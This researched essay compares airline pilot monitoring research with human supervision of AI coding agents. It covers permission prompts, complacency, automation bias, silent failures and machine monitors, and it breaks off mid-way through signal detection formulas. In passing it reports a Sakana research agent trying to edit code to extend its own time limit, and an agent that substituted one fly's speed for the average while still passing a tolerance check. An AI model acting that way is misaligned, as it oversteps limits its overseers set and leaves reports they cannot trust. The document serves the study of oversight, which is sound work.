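# What airline pilot monitoring research teaches about human supervision of AI agents

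## What a monitoring pilot does and what a supervisor of an AI agent does

An airliner has at least two pilots, and for most of a flight none of them steers it by hand. Automation follows a route the pilots have entered, and they check that it does so correctly. Regulators, psychologists and accident investigators have studied this checking for decades, because cockpit automation seldom fails and people often miss its failures.

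Since 2025 a job similar to the monitoring pilot's has spread well beyond aviation. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that turns a goal into steps and carries them out with software tools, for instance by running code, editing files or logging in to websites. Agents make mistakes, and the supervisor, often the user who set the goal, has to notice and stop them. Whether the findings about pilots hold for supervisors depends a good deal on how alike the two jobs are.

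### A routine flight

Before departure the crew enters the route into the flight management system, an onboard computer that calculates the aircraft's path and keeps track of its fuel. In the air the autopilot moves the control surfaces to follow that path, while the autothrottle sets engine power. Take a descent from 35,000 feet to a point on the route that the aircraft has to cross at 11,000 feet. Losing 24,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute takes 12 minutes. At an average of 360 knots over the ground the aircraft covers 72 nautical miles in that time, so the computer starts the descent about 72 miles out. (The real calculation also allows for wind and for slowing down.)

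The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the automation. The pilot monitoring watches the path, the systems and the pilot flying. The captain and first officer can each take either role, and they swap by saying so aloud. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes guidance on both roles, and its *AC 120-71A* (2003) preferred the term "pilot monitoring" to the older "pilot not flying".

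According to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), monitoring means comparing the aircraft's actual path with the path the crew expects. On the descent above, the pilot monitoring checks altitude and speed against what they should be at that distance from the crossing point. The pilot monitoring also checks the flight mode annunciator, a display that shows which function of the automation controls the path and the speed, or "who is doing what", as the FAA's *AC 120-71B* (2017) puts it. If the pilot flying has left the autopilot holding a fixed rate of descent, the aircraft descends as smoothly as it would in the correct mode, but the autopilot doesn't adjust for the crossing point, and the annunciator may give the only early sign of the mistake.

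The pilot monitoring also checks the other pilot's actions, such as whether the altitude set on the panel is the one the controller gave, and the computer's output. Pilots have a rule of thumb that a descent takes three nautical miles for every thousand feet, which gives 72 miles here, so a computed figure of 40 would be worth questioning. The FAA calls this a reasonableness check. Such checks are useful because pilots can miss their own errors. The FAA cites an airline-industry document in which pilots had failed to notice 44% of the errors they made in entering data or using the automation. It does not give the sample size, so the figure is better evidence that pilots miss such errors than of how often they do.

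Crews also routinely cross-check, which means that a second person or system verifies the same action or reading. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes a drill called "verbalize, verify, monitor". The pilot flying announces a change of automation mode, makes sure the other pilot is paying attention, and makes the change. Both pilots then watch what the aircraft does.

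When the aircraft deviates, the pilot monitoring intervenes in stages. They might call "one dot high", meaning that the aircraft is above the correct approach path by one mark on the instrument. The pilot flying should answer "correcting" and then correct the path. In the FAA's example, if two successive calls get no response, the pilot monitoring says "I have control, going around", breaks off the landing and becomes the pilot flying. Faults in the automation need a quicker response. If the aircraft rolls left when the crew expected a right turn, the pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and the autothrottle and flies by hand.

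In a crew of two, the pilot whose job is to watch also handles the radio, the checklists and the messages to the company, because the FAA wants such tasks kept away from the pilot flying as far as possible.

### A coding agent at work

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on routine research tasks. One task is to label a fly's leg movements on video as "stance" when the leg is on the ground and "swing" when it is in the air.

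The language model interprets that goal and breaks it into steps. Tracking software has already turned the video into a table of leg positions, frame by frame. The agent has to convert the positions into velocities, smooth them because the raw signal is spiky, and apply a cutoff, for example 20 millimetres a second, below which the leg counts as planted. The labels are meaningful only while the fly is walking, so the agent must also match its results to a second file that marks the walking frames. A coding agent does this by writing a program, running it, reading any errors, and revising the program or the plan. It leaves behind a file of labels, perhaps a plot, and a log of its actions.

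A person can supervise this work by approving actions beforehand, by watching the agent run, or by reviewing what it has finished.

A supervisor approves actions through permission prompts, in which the agent asks a person for approval before it acts. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that the system would ask before "actions of consequence". Users can often choose which actions trigger a prompt, and can also limit which folders the agent may open or how much computing time it may use. Passi and Singh call these advance settings "steering" and count approval points as part of live monitoring. When the company Sakana AI tested a research agent, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A prompt before that edit would have let a person decide whether to allow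 it. But a person who sees only a single step can't easily reconstruct the reasoning behind it, and an agent that needs approval for every step is much less useful.

Someone watching the run sees a scrolling log and, in some products, a live plan that changes as the agent hits obstacles. The lead researcher in the fly laboratory relies on a simpler check, plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates these legs, so the two lines should move in opposite directions. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. The plot doesn't show most of what the agent did, but he can read it at a glance.

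A supervisor who reviews finished work has more time and usually more to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which a reviewer would have had to read to learn how they reached the answer. Checking only the answer takes less work but can miss a faulty method. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used one fly's speed instead, and the result was still within the allowed tolerance because that speed happened to be close to the average. The laboratory's researchers discovered this only when they went through the agent's steps.

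### The two jobs side by side

| | Pilot monitoring | Supervisor of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the person watches | Flight path, automation mode, aircraft systems, the other pilot | Proposed actions, a running log, the finished work |
| What the person compares it with | The entered route, the controller's instructions, the expected mode, rules of thumb | The goal as the supervisor meant it, and accepted ways of doing such work |
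| How often faults occur | Seldom | More often, at a rate that varies with agent and task |
| How long there is to act | Seconds near the ground, often minutes at cruising height | No limit at a prompt; perhaps no time at all during a run; after the run, the harm may be done |
| How the person takes over | Calls out the deviation, then takes the controls | Refuses the action, stops the agent, corrects or reverses the work |

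The row on faults has the weakest support. The FAA writes that errors and deviations "rarely occur" in the cockpit, and Passi and Singh call failure a normal part of agents' work, but neither gives a rate that would allow a comparison.

Taking over, the last row in the table, also depends on the person seeing the need for it. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Supervision that exists in procedure but has little chance of catching or stopping a fault is nominal oversight.

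### Why aviation met the problem first

By the late 1970s, microprocessors were cheap and small enough to take over many of a pilot's tasks. Airlines had strong reasons to use them, which Wiener and Curry listed in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), a paper for NASA. More than half of aircraft accidents were attributed to "human error". Fuel prices were rising fast, and automatic systems could fly more economical routes. One analysis of a large US carrier suggested that a 3% saving in fuel could raise profits by 23%.

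Machines are very good at moment-to-moment control, so the human becomes the monitor who steps in when they fail. Wiener and Curry accepted that things were heading this way, and that people are poor at monitoring and likely to miss critical signals. But they disputed many engineers' conclusion that more automation would eliminate human error. Their best counterexample is the crash of a Swift Aire propeller plane off Los Angeles in 1979. The plane had a device that detects a loss of engine power on takeoff and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind, partly so that a hurried crew does not shut down the wrong engine. A broken hose triggered the device on the right engine, which was running normally. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the plane came down in the sea.

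Wiener and Curry pointed out that warning systems are also automation, in which the computer monitors the pilot rather than the reverse. They were not against automation, and they credited the ground proximity warning system with a dramatic drop in crashes into terrain, despite its many false alarms. Such a system is a machine monitor, meaning software that checks the behaviour of an aircraft or agent and issues a warning, blocks an action or hands the case to a person.

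Their discussion of the human monitor consisted mostly of questions. Does a person detect failures better while controlling the aircraft or while watching it? How long does it take to switch from passive watching to active control? Does monitoring get worse the longer a person watches? They invited readers in other industries, such as nuclear power, to ask the same questions.

### What can go wrong with watching

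Four terms recur in the research on these questions, and it is easy to run them together.

A *vigilance decrement* is a decline in the detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. A pilot on a night crossing might spot a small fuel discrepancy in the first half hour but miss the same discrepancy in the fifth hour. A supervisor might catch a wrong folder name early in an agent's log but read past it an hour later. Researchers measure this decline by comparing the detection rate, the share of real faults caught, early and late in the session. Wiener and Curry doubted that the existing experiments settled whether pilots show this decline. Most of the experiments had asked people to detect something simple, such as a light, whereas a pilot who checks the fuel has to work out the distance left, the time it will take and the rate of consumption.

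*Complacency* is checking automation less than its real risk of failure warrants, usually after it has worked well. It depends on the automation's record, so even a rested person can show it in the first minute. Wiener and Curry quote an airline training manager on good first officers who had spent eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. When they went back to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, they displayed "inactivity or complacency", and the airline doubled their en-route training time. This is one manager's impression, and inactivity may be a separate problem. The equivalent with an agent would be a researcher who plots the fly's legs after each of the first twenty runs, finds nothing wrong and stops plotting. Passi and Singh expect highly reliable agents to be harder to oversee for this reason. Wiener and Curry suspected that the worst case was intermediate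 reliability, where automation seems excellent but can still fail. Neither pair tested their guess in an experiment.

*Automation bias* is relying on an automated system's output or actions instead of looking for other evidence. The person may be fully alert but still rely on the wrong evidence. In 1976 a Texas International DC-9 was about to lift off from Denver at roughly 150 knots when its stall warning went off. Airspeed and pitch were normal, but the crew believed the warning, abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway. The example is imperfect because Wiener and Curry treat it as a case of false alarm and thought the pilots probably had little choice, with a split second to decide and a possible stall if they continued. A supervisor who reads in an agent's closing summary that all labels match the walking periods has less excuse for accepting the work without opening the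 plot.

A *silent failure* is a fault that sets off no alarm, error message or failed test. Whether a failure is silent depends on the fault, not on how closely anyone is watching. Wiener and Curry describe a Pan American Boeing 707 at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic whose autopilot disengaged so "gracefully" that the crew acted only once the aircraft was in a steep descending spiral. It lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. In the 1972 Eastern Airlines crash near Miami, the autopilot also disengaged unnoticed while the crew struggled with a faulty indicator lamp, but an altitude chime sounded and nobody reacted to it.

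An agent working for the fly laboratory could fail silently when it moves data between the programming languages Python and MATLAB. Python numbers the items in a list from zero, and MATLAB numbers them from one. If the agent doesn't correct for this, every label shifts by one video frame and marks the wrong moment of the fly's step. The program still runs without errors, and the plot looks plausible.

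## Four views on what the cockpit teaches

Researchers and companies hold at least four views on what the cockpit teaches people who supervise AI agents. The most pessimistic is that supervisors will fail as monitoring pilots have. A more hopeful view is that monitoring works if someone designs it, trains people for it and measures how well they do it. Others would rather have machines do the monitoring and people make the important decisions. A fourth view is that an agent may not resemble an autopilot closely enough for any of this to guide design.

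These are not four separate camps. Earl Wiener, of Wiener and Curry, supplied arguments for three of the four.

### Supervisors will fail as monitoring pilots have

Most of this case is more than forty years old. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made it in five pages, writing mainly about industrial plants and borrowing examples from the flight deck. Extended to agents, it goes like this:

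1. Nobody can watch a display on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour and still watch it well. People also check a system less the longer it has worked.
2. Someone who watches work instead of doing it loses the skills, and the up-to-date picture of the situation, that taking over requires.
3. When a machine decides faster than a person can, or weighs more than a person can, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.
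4. Supervising an AI agent puts a person in all of these conditions.
5. Therefore supervisors will miss serious faults and cope badly with the ones they notice, and they will get worse at both as they go on.

The half-hour figure comes from vigilance experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1950. Bainbridge concluded that alarms have to do the basic watching, but asked who would notice when the alarm system failed. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) applied the same reasoning to cockpits with computer displays and called the pilot's new job "a classic vigilance task". Wiener (1985), in *Cockpit Automation*, suspected that the equipment was hard to monitor because it was so dependable.

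Bainbridge compared experienced and inexperienced plant operators. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Since these skills fade without use, years of monitoring can leave an experienced operator performing like a beginner. That operator then has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Knowledge also fades without use, and even an expert needs time to rebuild some of it. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a monitor who has to step in immediately doesn't have that time.

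Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of people monitoring automated plants would never acquire the skills of the first. The first generation had once run the plants by hand and still relied on what they learned from it. The same thing could well be happening in programming, where people who learned by writing code now mostly read what agents write.

Premise 3 led Bainbridge to call the monitor's task "impossible". Engineers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then they ask the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can't confirm each step. They can only check the work from a distance, as with the fly laboratory's plot of two legs.

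Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Their slogan is "oversight degrades the overseer". They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at the research institute Data & Society. Passi also co-wrote the Passi and Singh paper, so the two papers aren't independent.

One view starts from the supervisor's workload. The supervisor has their own goal to pursue, and must also approve actions, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its possible consequences. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. After enough permission prompts, people stop looking closely at what they approve. And because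 the agent does the work, they get less practice at weighing evidence and doubting claims, which good supervision requires.

Mitchell and colleagues add a step that isn't in Bainbridge's paper. Developers train language models partly on human feedback, which can include users' approvals. A tired supervisor approves whatever reads fluently. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favour agents that write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which will make the next supervisor even less careful. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and doesn't show that it has happened.

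The evidence that ability declines is weaker than the slogan suggests. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into AI use in general, older work on automation, and developers' own accounts of losing focus. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a very different task from supervising a coding agent. They describe no study that follows supervisors of agents for months and counts the faults they catch, and they end the paper by calling for more research on the decline.

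Its conclusion is also milder than the slogan, since Mitchell and colleagues think supervisors fail under current designs and propose many remedies. Supervisors could record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, or review related actions as a batch. Employers could rotate people between tasks, or plant known errors in an agent's output to see who catches them. Bainbridge had warned against something similar, arguing that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone raised its failure rate on purpose. She also proposed remedies, such as a short spell of hands-on control in every shift.

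Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views. One is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines, so today's studies describe a passing phase. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to think supervising an agent is harder than searching, but they don't show that people can't learn to do it. Flying an airliner is also harder than searching, and pilots learn it through training that search engine users don't get.

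Another view is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since several of their remedies are tools. But users seldom read explanations closely, and an explanation can be wrong or can lead the reader to the agent's conclusion. Interfaces also can't cure fatigue after a long session or give supervisors expertise they lack.

The last is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated agents this good, that regulations require oversight now, and that users want conflicting things, so some failures will remain. Training on users' preferences won't solve this if users prefer fluent, agreeable answers to ones that make them think. They concede that users may also dislike systems designed to curb overreliance, which is a problem for their remedies.

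Two doubts about premise 4 deserve more attention than these. First, the vigilance argument depends on failures being rare, so it may not apply in full until agents fail less often than they do now. Second, Bainbridge ended her paper by calling people "impressive problem solvers" when they are not rushed, and a supervisor who reviews finished work often has more time than a pilot near the ground.

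### Monitoring works when someone designs it as a job

The optimists accept most of Bainbridge's diagnosis. They differ over what to blame for it:

1. When pilots monitor badly, the cause is often a condition that somebody else set. They have too many other tasks, displays that hide what the automation is doing, training that never explained it, or a captain whom nobody dares to correct.
2. Airlines and manufacturers have changed many of these conditions, and flying is very safe with automation in control and pilots watching it.
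3. Employers and developers can change the same conditions for supervisors of agents.
4. Therefore supervisors can watch agents well enough, provided that someone designs, trains and measures monitoring as a job.

Training illustrates the first premise. Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship* (2020) quotes a 2014 Flight Safety Foundation guide to monitoring, which states that many pilots poorly understand parts of the automation. The guide attributes this partly to training that emphasises "button pushing" over an accurate mental picture of what each mode does. A pilot who doesn't know what the aircraft should do in a given mode can't tell that it is doing something else, however closely they watch.

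The second pilot can fail for similar reasons. In 1978 an Allegheny Airlines jet crossed the runway threshold at Rochester, New York, at 184 knots, 61 knots too fast. It touched down about halfway along the runway and ran off the end. Investigators blamed the captain's lack of awareness of speed and descent rate, and listed the copilot's failure to make the required callouts as a contributing factor. On the optimists' reading, the crew didn't follow its monitoring procedure, and airlines can train crews to follow it. Wiener and Curry wanted operators "trained, motivated, and evaluated to monitor effectively". They also noticed that pilots put monitoring second to whatever event demands their attention, and advised designers to prevent peaks in workload so that pilots have time to monitor.

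Sellen and Horvitz apply lessons from the cockpit to AI most fully in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2024. Both work at Microsoft, which sells AI products under the name Copilot. They compare the human to a pilot, who gives directions and carries final responsibility, and the AI to a subordinate who helps.

One view draws four lessons from aviation. First, people monitor poorly over long periods. Second, they struggle to take over when they haven't been following events. In 1985, a China Airlines crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, became disoriented and fell 30,000 feet. Third, their skills fade, which is why airlines include faults in simulator sessions. Fourth, they defer too readily to machines and superiors. In the Tenerife disaster of 1977, the deadliest accident in aviation history, junior crew were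 reluctant to challenge their captain.

Sellen and Horvitz then turn these lessons into design advice. Developers should be careful about how much a system does before it involves the person, because people learn how a system behaves by working with it. Tutorials should include both right and wrong outputs, and the system should show how confident it is. Developers should also look for automation bias in usage data and change the interface when they find it. In the magazine version of *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz make an exception for work where the stakes are low and people understand the AI's behaviour well, and they admit that human control doesn't always produce better results.

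It is uncertain how much of this applies to agents. Sellen and Horvitz first circulated the paper in 2023, and many of their examples are assistants that draft or summarise while the person stays close to the work. According to Making Science Public's *From copilot to co-existence* (2026), a researcher named Sarkar argued in a reply, "When copilot becomes autopilot", that people are drifting towards giving up control. If Sarkar is right, developers who want to keep users engaged will have to work against what many users choose.

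Airline trainers told Wiener and Curry that copilots lost some flying ability on highly automated jets but regained it if they turned the automation off for a while before moving to older aircraft. Many pilots had discovered this for themselves. This is only the trainers' impression, but it suggests that practice can reverse the decline Bainbridge feared, at least in people who once had the skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who use agents also practice by regularly doing their own work unaided.

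The optimists' best evidence seems to be that airliners crash far less often than they did in 1980 and carry much more automation. But the improvement has many causes, and better monitoring by pilots is only one possible cause. If Wiener and Curry were right to credit the ground proximity warning system, part of the improvement came from a machine that monitors pilots.

Most deviations that a pilot misses do no harm, because the other pilot, an air traffic controller or an alarm catches them, or because nothing is in the way. A low accident rate therefore shows that these defences work in combination, but not how many faults the monitoring pilot catches, which anyone copying the role would want to know.

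Cost is another difficulty. An airline pays for two professionals in the cockpit and tests them regularly. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which people rarely need to step in and correct, may need the greatest investment in training. Someone who uses a coding agent usually has no partner and no simulator. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the supervisor not benefit from approving the work, but the user of a coding agent wants the task finished.

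### Machines should watch and people should decide

Wiener and Curry, who counted warning systems as automation too, treated automating control and automating monitoring as separate choices. The case for rearranging the work goes as follows:

1. Controlling and monitoring are separate tasks, and a designer can give either one to a person or to a machine.
2. A machine checks its thousandth action as carefully as its first, and a person does not.
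3. People are better than machines at weighing conflicting goals and handling unfamiliar situations, especially when they are actively involved.
4. Routine checks use up the attention that people need for those decisions.
5. Therefore machines should do the routine checking, and people should make the decisions that matter.

Wiener later argued that the old advice to use people as monitors "must be reconsidered". He wanted pilots back in a more active role, with software to support their decisions. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist and pilot, said in UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?* that monitoring is "a job for a robot, not a human being". He and Jonathan Schooler had found that 16 airline pilots missed a quarter of the altitude checks on a simulated flight.

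Choosing another airport in bad weather is the sort of decision people would keep for themselves. The captain has to weigh the forecast, the runway, the fuel price and the facilities for passengers and maintenance. Wiener and Curry imagined software that gathers this information and perhaps suggests a choice, and they predicted that the captain would still decide. Their reasons were complexity, the cost of software, legal liability and social pressure. Only complexity has much to do with who decides better, so premise 3 needs separate evidence.

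A related proposal is to improve what the person can see. Some aircraft have a head-up display, which shows flight information in the pilot's line of sight so that they can read it while looking out of the window. Litt (2025), in *Enough AI copilots we need AI HUDs*, wants more AI tools of this kind. A spellchecker is a simple example, because it marks doubtful words and leaves the writing to the person. Sellen and Horvitz also mention spellcheckers, as an example of software that monitors people. Litt doesn't think such tools are always better than automation. He would leave straight and level flight to an autopilot, but give the pilot manual control and good instruments after a bird strike.

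Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has acted on a version of the argument. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that software would replace most permission prompts for users on several of its plans. The company bases its case on how people use the prompts. Users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. At some point, 62% of users have bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In a test Anthropic ran, paid testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands and its software caught 89%. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

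The 97% figure doesn't prove much alone. Most commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. The gap between plans and prompts doesn't show that people catch more dangers in plans, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way. The figures on bypassing are stronger evidence, because a user who has turned the prompts off isn't supervising through them. All of these numbers come from a company that sells the product and promotes the new setting partly because it lets agents work longer without interruption.

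Anthropic's arrangement also differs from the one Wiener wanted, in which the person acts and software helps. In Claude Code the agent acts, other software checks it, and the person sets the goal and answers when something goes wrong. Wiener and Curry's diagram of possible arrangements lists high workload and fatigue where the pilot does everything, and boredom, complacency and eroding competence where machines both control and monitor. So the old proposal supports giving the checks to a machine, but not taking the person out of the work.

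Keeping the person involved in the work can also have drawbacks. Bainbridge cites a study in which people did better by hand when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. A programmer who writes all the code while software looks for mistakes also gives up much of the appeal of an agent.

Machine monitors don't always help, either. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and caution alerts, and the larger 747 had 455, which is a lot for a crew to sort through in an emergency. In the Rochester landing, the ground proximity warning went off three times and the captain carried on. A monitor that blocks an agent's action is harder to ignore, but it raises the same question Bainbridge asked about alarms, because there may be no person behind it to notice when it wrongly allows an action.

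### An agent is too unlike an autopilot

Several recent papers supply pieces of this argument, but none of them draws the whole conclusion. Put together, it runs:

1. What researchers know about monitoring pilots comes from people who watched equipment with a limited set of functions.
2. An agent makes its own plan from a goal in plain language and carries it out through whatever software it can reach, so nobody can list in advance what it might do or how it might fail.
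3. Agents can act faster than people can follow, several at a time, and some of what they do is irreversible.
4. A safeguard that worked in one setting is a reliable guide to another only if the conditions it depended on are present there too.
5. Therefore designers should learn from studies of people supervising agents, and should not build on findings from the cockpit.

Passi and Singh say agents are set apart by their ability to plan from plain language and their connections to other software. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, says such systems can take a broader range of actions than cockpit automation, and that these actions are harder to anticipate. On premise 3, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that emergency stops and rollbacks may not always work for agents, particularly when they interact with one another or take irreversible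 actions.

In AIN's *If You Believe the Hype, We Should All Be Looking for Work* (2024), an aviation columnist argues nearly the opposite. He takes five observations about AI by the engineer Missy Cummings, including that its failures are hard to predict and that programmers' errors replace operators' errors, and suggests replacing "AI" with "flight deck automation". Most of the list still makes sense. The Swift Aire crash, in which a safety device set off the mistake it was meant to prevent, fits it well. Cockpit automation looks more predictable now because investigators have spent decades explaining how it fails.

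The differences also don't all affect the supervisor's job in the same way. Bainbridge noted that operators can shut some processes down but have to keep an aircraft flying. Stopping an agent halfway through a data analysis usually does little harm, which makes the supervisor's job easier than the pilot's. Mitchell and colleagues agree that agents differ from earlier systems, but think this makes the old warnings more urgent. Someone could therefore accept the first three premises and still expect supervisors to do worse than pilots.

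The conclusion may also be too strong. Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* still recommends Wiener and Curry's questions, with changes and additions, to people who build autonomous aircraft, 45 years after they were written. Aviation's questions can be useful in other fields even where its answers don't apply. A designer who doesn't know whether programmers will develop pilots' habits can still learn from aviation to measure how many faults the person supervising catches.

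### The factual questions on which they part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can measure:

1. Do supervisors catch fewer faults as a session goes on, or after an agent has worked well for a long time? If they don't, the argument from Bainbridge loses its first premise. If they do, it matters which of the two is responsible, since a break can help with fatigue but won't make anyone less trusting.
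2. Do agents fail often enough to keep people alert? The vigilance research mostly concerns rare signals. Agents that fail every hour may be easier to supervise than agents that fail once a month.
3. Can people find silent failures when they have time to look? Those who expect supervisors to fail think that much of an agent's work is beyond checking. The optimists need supervisors to succeed here, because training people to respond to alarms won't help with a fault that sets none off.
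4. Does supervising an agent for months make a person worse at the underlying work, and does regular practice prevent it? Mitchell and colleagues' slogan depends on the answer.
5. How much do training, clearer roles and a second checker raise the detection rate? The optimists need a gain that is large enough to matter and cheap enough for employers who don't run airlines.
6. Do machine monitors catch more than people do, and do they miss different faults? If both miss the same ones, adding a person behind the machine gains little.
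7. Do people make better decisions once machines take over the routine checks? Casner and Anthropic expect freed attention to go to the things that matter. Wiener and Curry's diagram suggests that some of it will go nowhere.
8. Which differences between aircraft and agents change what a person can catch? Someone who rejects the comparison needs to show that the results differ, since a long list of differences in the equipment would not be enough.
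9. When supervisors do notice a fault, can they still stop it or undo the damage? If they usually can't, then better attention, training and displays will leave the outcome much as it was.

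## Whether attention falls when people watch agents

Bainbridge's argument depends on people catching fewer faults the longer they watch, or the longer a system has worked well. Researchers using flight simulators have found good evidence that people become less vigilant when automation behaves consistently, but much less evidence that they tire during a session. In the one large test with AI agents, results got worse as sessions went on, but the test can't show why.

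### Automation that behaves the same way every time

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple PC flight simulation. Each person kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while a program monitored the aircraft's gauges. The person also had to catch any malfunction the program missed. The program detected a constant share of malfunctions for some people, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

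Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described what looks like one of these experiments in more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. They tested 24 people, described only as adults aged 19 to 43, on a flight-like task, so the result may not hold for airline crews.

Four gauges produced 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. At the high setting, the program corrected 14 and left two for the person. At the low setting, it corrected nine and left seven. A malfunction the program missed was easy to overlook, because the green "OK" light stayed on and the only sign was a pointer that had moved away from the middle of its scale. The person had ten seconds to press the right key. The experimenters had told everyone to focus on the target and the fuel, but also to supervise the program, which they said was not completely reliable.

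During the first ten minutes the two groups did about equally well. From then on, people whose program kept changing caught significantly more of the malfunctions the program missed, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. People with an unchanging program continued to catch few. Both groups had an average of four or five malfunctions to catch per block and watched for the same length of time, so neither tiredness nor the rarity of faults explains the difference.

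Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and if they keep encountering it in the same way, they stop questioning that view. Langer thought that routine, repetition and very high or very low workload encourage this. A program that keeps changing gives its supervisor a reason to keep questioning how good it is.

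In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues also report that people who had only the gauges to watch caught malfunctions very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the program's reliability changed. So the people in the main experiment were able to see the faults, but they had other work and left the gauges to the program.

One result from the 24-person experiment suggests that frequent failures by an agent would not keep its supervisor alert. People whose program missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better than people whose program missed two. A supervisor with other things to do can apparently get used to a system that misses nearly half of what it should catch, provided it does so consistently. The evidence is thin, because with 24 people spread over four versions of the experiment, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

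### What pilots think about while they monitor

In an earlier experiment, published in 2014, the NASA psychologist Casner and his colleague Schooler had 18 professional Boeing 747-400 pilots fly an arrival into New York in a full simulator. Every two minutes they asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task in hand, something else to do with the flight, such as planning ahead, or something unrelated.

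Automation did free the pilots to think ahead. When they used the higher of two automation levels, 56% of their answers were about the wider flight, compared with 29% at the lower level. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common at both levels. They depended more on how the flight was going, making up 21% of answers when the pilot was on course to meet the required altitudes and speeds but only 7% when the pilot was missing one. The comparison between levels is loose because the pilots chose the level themselves and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower one.

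In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) then looked at whether such thoughts made pilots miss things. Sixteen 747-400 pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours each, acted as pilot monitoring and had to call out altitudes as the aircraft descended to them. They missed 35 of 142 calls, and only one pilot made all nine calls.

Pilots showed no vigilance decrement. They did about as well on the third call of a flight segment as on the first. The segments averaged only 16.5 minutes, much shorter than an ocean crossing, but in laboratory experiments most of the decline usually appears within the first 15 minutes. Casner and Schooler think their pilots avoided the decline because they never stared at the instruments for long. In 22% of the experimenter's checks, the pilot monitoring was busy with something else, such as talking to air traffic control.

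That other work made pilots much more likely to miss calls. They made 82% of the calls due while they were only monitoring, but 42% of those due while they were talking or operating equipment.

While the automation was flying, pilots also reported unrelated thoughts at 41% of the checks when they were monitoring and at 21% when they were the pilot flying, although they were mostly watching the same automation in both roles. Their thoughts were at least as likely to wander at the start of the segment as later, perhaps because they already knew from experience how rarely they would be needed.

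The pilots also seem to have had some control over when their minds wandered. On the approach, which had gaps between altitude calls, 84% of unrelated thoughts fell in those gaps. Pilots who reported such a thought there had usually made the preceding call. On the arrival, where one call followed another, only 39% of unrelated thoughts fell in a gap. Pilots who reported an unrelated thought on the arrival had made 68% of the preceding calls, compared with 91% for pilots who were thinking about the flight.

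Casner and Schooler link 23 of the 35 missed calls to other work, wandering thoughts or both, and none to a decline over time. The count of 23 probably overstates how many misses other work and wandering thoughts can explain. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 36% of all checks, so some would have occurred near a missed call by chance, and pilots could report a thought almost two minutes after the call.

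Users of coding agents also seldom watch continuously. They answer messages or start another task while the agent runs, so the simulator findings on competing work probably apply to them more directly than the classic vigilance experiments do.

### Two ways to catch less

A falling detection rate can mean that a person has become worse at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, or that they can still tell them apart but now want stronger evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory can distinguish these explanations.

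Suppose that every permission prompt leaves the supervisor with an impression of how dangerous it looks. Safe prompts mostly look harmless and dangerous ones mostly look worse, but the two groups overlap. The supervisor refuses anything that looks worse than some threshold. Refusing a dangerous prompt is a hit, and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, two numbers describe the supervisor:

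d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

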